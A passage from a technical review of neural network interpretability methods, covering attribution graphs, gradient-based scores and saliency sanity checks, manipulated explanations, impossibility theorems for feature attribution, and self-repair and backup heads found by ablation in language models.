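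On that one prompt, the result matches the original model's output exactly. With attention and normalisation fixed, an earlier feature affects a later one only through additions and multiplications by constants. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the gradient of $t$'s input with respect to $a_s$, with all the nonlinear parts frozen. This is gradient times activation once more. Because everything between the two features is now linear, the input to $t$ equals the sum of its incoming connections, with no approximation error.

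This exactness holds only for the replacement model, which can reach the same output as the original model by a different route. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues altered features in the original model and compared the resulting changes with the graph's predictions. The changes were generally qualitatively consistent with the predictions, with some deviations.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The researchers cut it down by keeping the features and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain.

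For example, the small model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, a path runs from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and from there to the output. Other features represent being inside an acronym that already starts with N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which words the attention heads attend to. The graph cannot show this effect because the method freezes the attention weights, so it traces what information moves from one word to another but not what caused it to move.

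### From Dallas to Austin

A companion study by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. This takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues tested whether they could find a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using its ordinary neurons, without a trained transcoder.

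They wrote 50 questions of this type and used RelP with a baseline of zero. The output measure was the sum of the five highest logits, and they kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum, after excluding 12 neurons by hand. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. Each already had an automatically written description of what activates it. The researchers used these descriptions to pick out 23 neurons and sort them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with different units.

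To test the groups, the researchers multiplied every activation in one group by a factor between −4 and 4 and let the model continue. A factor of 0 would be zero ablation, and a negative factor reverses the group's contribution. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer.

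They also rescaled the highest-scoring neuron of the "say a capital" group by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In most cases, rescaling this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the model handles the step from state to capital separately, because it can still reach the state when that step fails.

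The test of the six groups is weaker evidence that the circuit explains the answer. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, chose a factor for each group, and left the other 234 neurons in the circuit without a role. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group and describe them.

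## Testing whether gradient scores reflect the network

A gradient score can look convincing without depending on anything the network has learned. Researchers first noticed this in image classifiers, where they display the input pixels' scores as a picture called a saliency map. A map that outlines the right object is easy to trust. Most tests of gradient scores come from work on these maps, and some are less useful for neurons and attention heads.

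### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks. The first replaces the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the saliency maps before and after. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. The second trains another copy of the network on images with shuffled labels and compares the two copies' maps.

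The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses the gradient with respect to the channels of the last convolutional layer, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed as the weights became random. This method sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, and its maps are much sharper than those of the plain gradient.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird in one example after several blocks of the network had been randomised. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline, so the image remains visible whatever the gradient is. But when the comparison kept the scores' signs, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and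 text classification* (2021) reports the same fall in correlation for integrated gradients after only the last layer was randomised.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why guided backpropagation produces such clear images. Suppose a patch of the image has the values (1, 0), and four filters are active on it: two copies of (1, 1) and two of (1, −1). The next layer gives one copy of each filter a weight of 1 and the other a weight of −1. The gradient with respect to the patch is the weighted sum of the filters, which is zero. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the sum becomes (2, 0), which is the original patch at twice the brightness.

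In a random network with many filters, every active filter overlaps positively with the image patch, so averaging these filters cancels their other components and recovers the patch. Nie and colleagues prove that, when such a network has one convolutional layer, the guided map approaches the input image as the number of filters grows, whichever class the map is meant to explain. A trained network's filters respond only to certain patches, such as those with edges, so the map becomes a filtered copy of the image.

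They also made a slight change to a photograph of a panda that caused VGG-16 to label it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the guided map stayed almost the same.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had biased the results. An image from a digit collection contains only the digit, so maps from a trained network and a random one could both reasonably highlight it. They designed tasks in which the right map was known and a random network was unlikely to produce it. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The guided maps highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one.

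Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the weights in some tasks. This is compatible with the analysis by Nie and colleagues, since the convolutional layers can learn to filter out baboons. The result doesn't show that the map would change if it were computed for a different class in the same network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test has a more basic problem. Any change in the map improves a method's score, so a method that outputs random noise gets an excellent score. The gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which may help to explain why gradient methods also score well.

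A gradient map can also change too much when weights are randomised. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on it, so an accurate map should give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry activations past each block, the logits stayed correlated with the original ones after a layer's weights were randomised, so the map should also stay partly the same.

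Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, covering the highest-scoring regions with a blurred copy of the image and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which almost reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. One possible reason is that a map resembling a filtered copy of the photograph highlights the object's edges, and blurring those edges harms the classification whether or not the map is specific to the class.

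The randomisation test can rule out a method that gives the same scores to a trained network and a completely random one, but it cannot rank the methods that pass. It is easy to apply to internal units by randomising the layers above them and scoring the units again. Gradient times activation scores need some care in interpretation because the activation stays the same when only later layers change. Binder and colleagues show that channels with large activations are likely to keep contributing strongly to the output after randomisation. Comparing signed scores as well as their sizes makes it easier to see what the gradient adds.

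### Similar inputs with different scores

A network that outputs the larger of its two inputs has a gradient of (1, 0) at (1.01, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, 1.01). The two points are nearly identical and the output is 1.01 at both, but all the importance moves from the first input to the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same reversal. At either point, setting the input that received all the importance to zero lowers the output by only 0.01, because the network then outputs the other input, which is 1.

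Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that image classifiers have the same weakness on a large scale. They started with an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$, usually the saliency map of an unrelated image. They then searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimised

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the saliency map, $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. After a few thousand steps, a photograph of a dog had the saliency map of a cat, and the change to the photograph was barely visible.

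They repeated this on 100 images for each of six methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. Every image kept its classification, and the output vector typically changed by about 0.001. Similar attacks worked on three other networks.

The explanation is geometric. Images that share a given output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short move along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. Replacing each ReLU with a softplus, which rounds off its corner, limits the bending. Dombrowski and colleagues computed the map from a network smoothed this way and recovered something close to the original map. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could target the smoothed network instead, but was much less successful.

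These altered images came from a deliberate search, so they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary photograph has a misleading map. The gradient is the true slope at both the original and the altered image, but it is a mistake to treat that slope as a stable description of how the network handles this kind of image.

The same geometry applies to the layers above an internal unit, although the experiments manipulated only pixel scores. A score averaged over hundreds of prompts is less vulnerable to this problem than a map of one image. To test a result from a single prompt, such as an attribution graph, a researcher can reword the prompt slightly and check whether the same units still score highest.

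### Changing the gradients and keeping the predictions

It is also possible to change the network instead of the input. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out in 2020 that the softmax ignores any amount added equally to all the logits. Someone could therefore add the same function $k(x)$ to every logit:

$$\ell_c'(x) = \ell_c(x) + k(x)$$

The new classifier gives the same probabilities as the old one on every input, but the gradient of each logit differs by the gradient of $k$, which can be anything. A saliency map of a single logit may therefore reflect nothing about how the network tells the classes apart.

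This result also applies directly to internal units. Using logit differences or probabilities avoids the problem, because the added function cancels in a logit difference and leaves probabilities unchanged. It still affects the sum of the five highest logits, which Arora and colleagues used for the question about Dallas.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone can train a model to have misleading explanations, because functions that agree on real data can have different gradients. This is possible because real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. In a simple case, suppose two input features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in real data. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $5x_1 - 4x_2$ then agree on every real example, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4).

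Ablation has the same problem. If both inputs are 1, setting the first to zero lowers the three functions by different amounts (1, 0 and 5), because the resulting combination of inputs never occurs in the data. Correlated neurons create the same ambiguity, so a realistic replacement value matters for gradient estimates as well as for ablations.

### Semantic Pullbacks

Several researchers have tried to repair the backward pass. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2026) starts by treating each layer's gates as constants, as RelP does. A layer then acts on its input as a matrix, and the pullback sends the output score back through the transposes of these matrices. In a plain ReLU network, the pullback equals the gradient.

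The new step is to soften the ReLU gates in the backward pass. A ReLU normally blocks the backward signal completely when its input is just below zero and passes all of it when the input is just above. Satkiewicz and colleagues argue that a feature is usually only partly active on a given image, so they want to average the pullback over similar images. If a ReLU's input is normally distributed around $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gate is $\Phi(z/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a ReLU with an input of −0.1 passes 31% of the signal instead of none, and one with an input of 0.1 passes 69% instead of all. They leave the forward pass unchanged, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues smoothed the network in both directions.

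A second version, the double pullback, moves the image a short way along the first pullback and computes another pullback at the shifted image. It is mainly for networks with attention, where a single pullback often highlights the background.

The researchers compared these methods with standard ones on 1,000 images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Infidelity measures the gap between the output changes that the scores predict and those that occur when the image changes. Maximum sensitivity measures how much the map changes under a slight change to the image. The two correlations measure how well the scores track effects on the output. These are some of the results for ResNet50:

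| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft pullback | 65 | 0.157 | 0.101 | 0.531 |
| Gradient | 598 | 1.120 | 0.015 | 0.260 |
| Gradient times input | 423 | 1.143 | −0.008 | 0.315 |
| Guided GradCAM | about 263,000 | 0.271 | 0.039 | 0.593 |

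The soft pullback is clearly more stable than the gradient and has about a ninth of its infidelity. Its maps for different classes are nearly uncorrelated, so it also passes a check that guided backpropagation tends to fail. Its faithfulness correlation of 0.1 is higher than those of the established methods but still low. Satkiewicz and colleagues claim that it has the highest monotonicity correlation too, but in their own results Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation, has a higher one. Their comparison leaves out LRP, which had done well in the occlusion test by Binder and colleagues.

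All these experiments score pixels in image classifiers. Satkiewicz and colleagues propose extending soft pullbacks to hidden neurons and to text, but have not yet dealt with bias terms. Soft pullbacks are a promising way to draw saliency maps, but they are untested for finding circuits because no one has compared them with the ablation of internal units.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Occlusion tests have the same weakness as zero ablation. A network that has never seen a photograph with grey patches may fail because of the patches themselves rather than the information they hide. Hooker and colleagues (2019) therefore removed the highest-scoring pixels from both the training and the test images, trained a new network on what was left, and measured its accuracy. If the scores had picked out the important pixels, accuracy should fall faster than when pixels are removed at random.

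The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did not do clearly better than random removal. Only certain methods that combine the scores from many noisy copies of each image did.

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but the test then measures how much information the pixels contain for a new network, which may differ from what the original network used. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct score gives the first pixel all the importance. But when that pixel is removed, the retrained network can use the second, so accuracy doesn't fall and the correct score looks wrong.

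For internal units, the equivalent would be to remove neurons and retrain the network. That suits pruning, as in Mozer and Smolensky's experiments, but it is a poor test of what the units did in the original network, because retraining lets the remaining units take over their function.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a feature's score under integrated gradients or SHAP, another popular method, may carry no information about how a small change in that feature affects the output.

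A model with one input is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and consider three models:

$$f_A(x) = |x - 0.5| - 0.5 \qquad f_B(x) = 0.5 - |x - 0.5| \qquad f_C(x) = 0$$

All three models output 0 at both the baseline and the input. The integrated gradients score must equal the difference between those two outputs, so it is 0 in every case. Yet a slight increase in the input raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. The plain gradient distinguishes the models because it is 1 for the first, −1 for the second and 0 for the third.

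The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Complete here means conservation, as defined for integrated gradients, except that the baseline output can be an average:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\,f(X)$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $\mu$ is the baseline, which can be a single input or a whole dataset. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

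There are two assumptions. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the small range of values that the question is about. Second, for every behaviour under consideration, the class of possible models must contain a model that has that behaviour inside the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption when the behaviour itself is piecewise linear.

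Now choose any two behaviours inside the range, such as rising and falling, and let someone guess from the score which one the model has. Specificity is the lowest chance of guessing correctly across all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest chance across all those with the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, however the person uses the score,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

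Guessing with a fair coin makes both numbers 0.5, which already reaches this limit. The proof constructs a pair of models, like $f_A$ and $f_B$, that have the same score but differ in the property in question.

The theorem applies to two practical tasks. One is algorithmic recourse, which involves working out which way to change a feature, such as whether a higher income would help a loan application. The other is detecting spurious features, which involves checking whether the output responds to something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A positive score doesn't show that increasing the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

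Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They retrained each network ten times and compared the scores with the real effect of changing each feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

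These scores can still be meaningful under the theorem. They are exactly right for a linear model, and knowledge of how a network was trained could rule out the cases where they mislead. The theorem also covers only small changes near the actual input, not the larger change an ablation makes. Integrated gradients measures that larger change exactly when a single unit moves alone. The same mathematics would apply to an internal layer if the layers above it were flexible enough, so a unit's positive score does not establish that raising its activation slightly will raise the output.

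Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then looking for a method that "directly optimizes the task". The simplest version is to change the feature and run the model again. To detect a spurious feature, they draw $n$ random values near the original and check whether any of them changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$. This never raises a false alarm, and its chance of finding a real effect of that size is at least

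$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the range and $L$ is the steepest slope that the model can have. If the fraction is 0.1, then 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance. The cost grows exponentially when several features can change together. For ten pixels, they estimate about 20,000 runs in one example. Learned masks are a cheaper option, and Arora and colleagues argue that their Matryoshka Attribution escapes the theorem because it trains its scores on the task's own loss.

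### Checking scores against ablations

The most direct test for internal units is to compute their gradient scores, ablate or patch a sample of them, and compare the scores with the measured effects, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did for GPT-2 Large. Kramár and colleagues (2024) studied where attribution patching goes wrong and proposed a corrected version, AtP\*, that addresses two kinds of error.

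The first occurs when attention is saturated. An attention head scores each earlier token and uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights. Suppose two tokens have scores of 10 and 0, so nearly all the weight is on the first. If patching lowers the first score to −10, its weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005. The slope of the softmax at the starting point is only about 0.000045, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.0009, over a thousand times too small. AtP\* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the later steps. RelP freezes these weights, so it misses this kind of effect altogether.

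The second kind of error comes from cancellation. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later MLP layer, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the effect through the MLP layer by 10%, the estimated total is 0.05, which is 90% too low. AtP\* repeats the backward pass several times, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. The pass that blocks the MLP layer gives the head a score of 5, which raises its average and keeps it from disappearing from the ranking.

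This correction takes roughly one backward pass per layer. The corrected score also no longer estimates the head's total effect, which is still 0.5, so it is better for choosing which units to patch than for reporting how much they matter. Kramár and colleagues add a sampling procedure that patches some of the remaining units to estimate the probability that the ranking missed an important one.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, made token by token in two models that write out their reasoning. The models judged ethical dilemmas with and without a suggestion from the user that the person describing the situation was in the wrong. To find where the suggestion took effect, the researchers trained a small module that edits the residual stream at every token, halfway through the model. For the same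 written response, the edits make the model's predictions under one prompt resemble its predictions under the other.

They used integrated gradients to divide the improvement among the edits. For each response, they then separately removed each of the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones, and correlated the scores with the measured effects.

| Model | Integrated gradients (median correlation) | Size of the edit alone |
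|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The second column is a useful control because a large edit is likely to have a large effect whatever the gradient is. Integrated gradients does better than edit size in both models, but only modestly in the DeepSeek model. Each correlation uses only ten edits, half of them chosen for their extreme scores, so a high correlation is easier to get than it would be across all the tokens.

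The scores describe the module's edits, which reproduce only part of the suggestion's effect. In the DeepSeek model, the edits closed 47.8% of the gap between the two sets of predictions. Im and colleagues therefore used the scores only to form a hypothesis. High scores were concentrated on the words of the question and on filler such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation, so the team patched the original model's activations at those tokens. The patching moved the model's predictions towards those it makes under the other prompt. This result is evidence about the model itself and does not depend on the gradient scores being accurate.

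## Compensation and joint effects between units

Patching a sample of units tests whether a score predicts the effect of changing one unit at a time. A score can pass that test perfectly and still mislead about two units together, as a pair of very small networks shows. Each network has two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and both units have an activation of 1:

$$y_{\text{OR}} = \min(1,\; h_1 + h_2) \qquad y_{\text{AND}} = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - 1)$$

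Both networks output 1. The OR network would do so with either unit alone, while the AND network needs both.

| Measurement | Each unit in the OR network | Each unit in the AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after removing this unit alone | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rise after removing both units and restoring this one | 1 | 0 |

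Removing one unit from the OR network leaves the output at min(1, 1) = 1, so each unit scores 0. The gradient for each unit is also 0, because the sum of 2 is above the cap and a slight change in either unit has no effect. But removing both units lowers the output to 0, so a researcher who deleted every unit with a score of 0 would delete both and break the network. In the AND network, removing either unit lowers the output to 0, so each unit scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output.

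Integrated gradients raises both units together from 0 to 1. In the OR network, the slope with respect to each unit is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. In the AND network, it is 0 and then 1, so the average slope is 0.5 in both networks.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. A researcher starts with every unit removed, restores the units one at a time, and records how much each one raises the output. A unit's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders. In the OR network, the first unit restored adds 1 and the second adds nothing, while in the AND network the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each unit comes first in one of the two orders, so every unit in both networks gets 0.5. The scores add up to the output, as they do for integrated gradients, but neither method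 can distinguish a network with a spare unit from one that needs every unit.

### Removing units in pairs

Ablating the two units together does distinguish the networks. The interaction between units $u$ and $v$ is the effect of removing both, minus the effects of removing each one separately:

$$I(u,v) = \text{effect}(u,v) - \text{effect}(u) - \text{effect}(v)$$

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 in the OR network and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the AND network. An interaction of zero means that the joint effect equals the sum of the two individual effects.

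Meyes and colleagues compared the effect of removing two neurons together with the sum of their separate effects. They did this in the first hidden layer of their digit classifier, whose 20 neurons form 190 pairs. The joint effect exceeded the sum by the most for neurons 4 and 16. The network still recognised more than half of the 6s when either neuron 12 or neuron 19 alone was removed, but failed on them when both were missing. Improvements could also exceed the sum, as when removing neurons 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 percentage points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 when they were removed separately.

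Meyes and colleagues take these results as a sign of redundancy, where two neurons represent the same features and either can stand in for the other. That may be right, but accuracy can show the same pattern even when the neurons represent different features. Suppose the right digit leads its nearest rival by 3 logits and two unrelated neurons each contribute 2 logits to that lead. Removing either neuron reduces the lead to 1, which leaves the answer correct, but removing both reduces it to −1 and makes the answer wrong. The two effects simply add in logits, with no interaction, so the OR pattern comes entirely from the threshold between right and wrong answers. Tests for redundancy should therefore measure interactions in logits as well as in accuracy.

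Testing every pair soon requires a lot of compute. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and the 250,880 MLP neurons of Mishra's distilled 1.5B model form about 31 billion. Testing pairs also misses effects that depend on three or more units. Such effects may matter for Mishra's groups of 100 neurons, since removing a group usually raised the loss even though the changes in loss from removing its neurons one at a time summed to a negative number.

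### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In an OR network, the second unit does the same thing whether or not the first is present. In language models, however, later units change their contributions when an earlier one is missing. This self-repair happens within a single forward pass, with no change to the weights, so it differs from recovery through retraining. After Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, one more round of training brought its top-five accuracy back to within a percentage point of the original. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, likewise treat recovery from a corrupted prompt as a separate problem.

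Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. The model has to end the sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested it on 100,000 such sentences. It preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which carry out three steps:

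1. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the repeated subject) use this signal to turn the attention of later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the activation one head sent to the output layer with its activation from a sentence with three unrelated names. They kept every other attention head at its original value, so the change could not affect them. Replacing the activation of any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the logit difference. When they passed a name directly through the weights of each of these heads, it was among the top five output tokens more than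 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two more heads, called negative name movers, have the opposite effect and lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, including the right one. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

Wang and colleagues then removed the name movers with mean ablation. Other heads, which they call backup name movers, began to copy the right name instead, although these heads normally contribute little to the output on this task. A search that ablates one head at a time in the intact model would tend to miss the backup heads and underestimate how much the three regular name movers contribute.

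The researchers took their averages over sentences with three different names to remove the information that a name was repeated. They did this separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar the same. Zero ablation gave noisy results.

Joint importance was even clearer in the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP layer except the first and the model still performed well, but when they removed all the MLP layers after the first, it could not do the task. They left the MLP layers intact in the rest of the study, so the 26 heads explain the behaviour only with those layers in place. The circuit did better on tests of completeness than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest of those tests.

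### Whole layers in a larger model

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways.

The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The researchers computed it by direct logit attribution, holding the final normalisation fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers respond. They ablated the layer by replacing its activations with those from 15 other prompts in turn.

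The total effect of ablating a layer should normally be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation.

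Together these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers. At attention layer 23 of 32, where the relationship was strongest, they accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. Attention layers did more of the compensating after early ablations. After an ablation at layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers that had stopped suppressing the answer.

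A toy model by McGrath and colleagues shows why the total effect alone cannot separate these two responses. A unit has the activation $x = u$, where $u$ is the input, and a later unit computes $f$, so the output is $y = x + f$. Now set $x$ to zero:

| | $f$ before ablation | $f$ after ablation | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: $f = -x$ | $-u$ | 0 | 0 |
| Backup: $f = 0$ while $x = u$, otherwise $u$ | 0 | $u$ | $u$ |

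In both cases, the ablation leaves the output unchanged and $f$ rises by $u$. But the later unit was already cancelling the first one under erasure, while under backup it did nothing until the ablation.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Dropout switches off random units during training, which favors networks with redundant parts. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues instead conjecture that training updates might occasionally break part of a network, and that a network with backups would suffer less when this happened.

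### Single heads on ordinary text

An entire layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual attention heads on general text. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens of The Pile, the collection on which the model was trained. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

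where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of models from several families showed self-repair. It was rarely complete on average and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens, ablating a helpful head even raised the correct logit. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of that effect had no clear relationship to the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all of this.

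One mechanism was just the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after ablation, and no later heads or MLP layers respond, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

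If the correct logit is 10, a head contributed 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks enough to make $S/S'$ 1.02, then the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution, although no other unit has compensated for its removal.

Across many layers, this rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this figure a rough indication, because the ratio takes extreme values on some tokens and they had to cap it between 0 and 100%. How often the normalisation divisor shrinks also depends on the replacement value. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding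 the normalisation fixed.

In the other mechanism, individual neurons erase part of a head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to that head by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this erasure. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of tokens, so freezing a fixed list of a few neurons would not remove the problem.

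Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can still work despite self-repair. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and a head can lose half its measured effect and still stand out. Errors are more likely for borderline units, which a search may wrongly include or exclude if self-repair compensates for some more than others.

They also offer a tentative explanation for the backup heads, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads may be able to perform the same task, and the first to do so may also remove the signal that the task still needs doing. As evidence, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads began to copy names. On general text, the backup heads sometimes copied names without any ablation. The hypothesis has exceptions, since some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous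 token, do not seem to be self-repaired.

### Measuring ablations as doses

The studies so far compared an intact model with an ablated one. Those two measurements cannot show whether a later unit switches on after the damage or responds gradually to the strength of an earlier unit's signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* addresses this by changing the earlier unit in steps. It argues that compensation comes from a fixed relationship between units already present in the intact model.

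The researchers start with pairs of prompts that have opposite right answers. A core unit has the activation $a(x)$ on the first prompt and $a(x')$ on its partner. From these they compute a midpoint and a contrast:

$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2} \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

If they overwrite the core unit's activation with a value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit's activation unchanged. A dose of −1 replaces it with the unit's activation from the partner prompt, and a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two, which favours neither answer.

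Take the earlier unit with an activation of 2.6 on one input and 2.4 on another, and suppose those two inputs are partners. The midpoint is 2.5 and the contrast is −0.2. Replacing 2.6 with the mean of 2.5 gives a dose of 0, and replacing it with 2.4 gives a dose of −1. Zero ablation gives

$$\lambda(0) = \frac{2(2.5 - 0)}{-0.2} = -25$$

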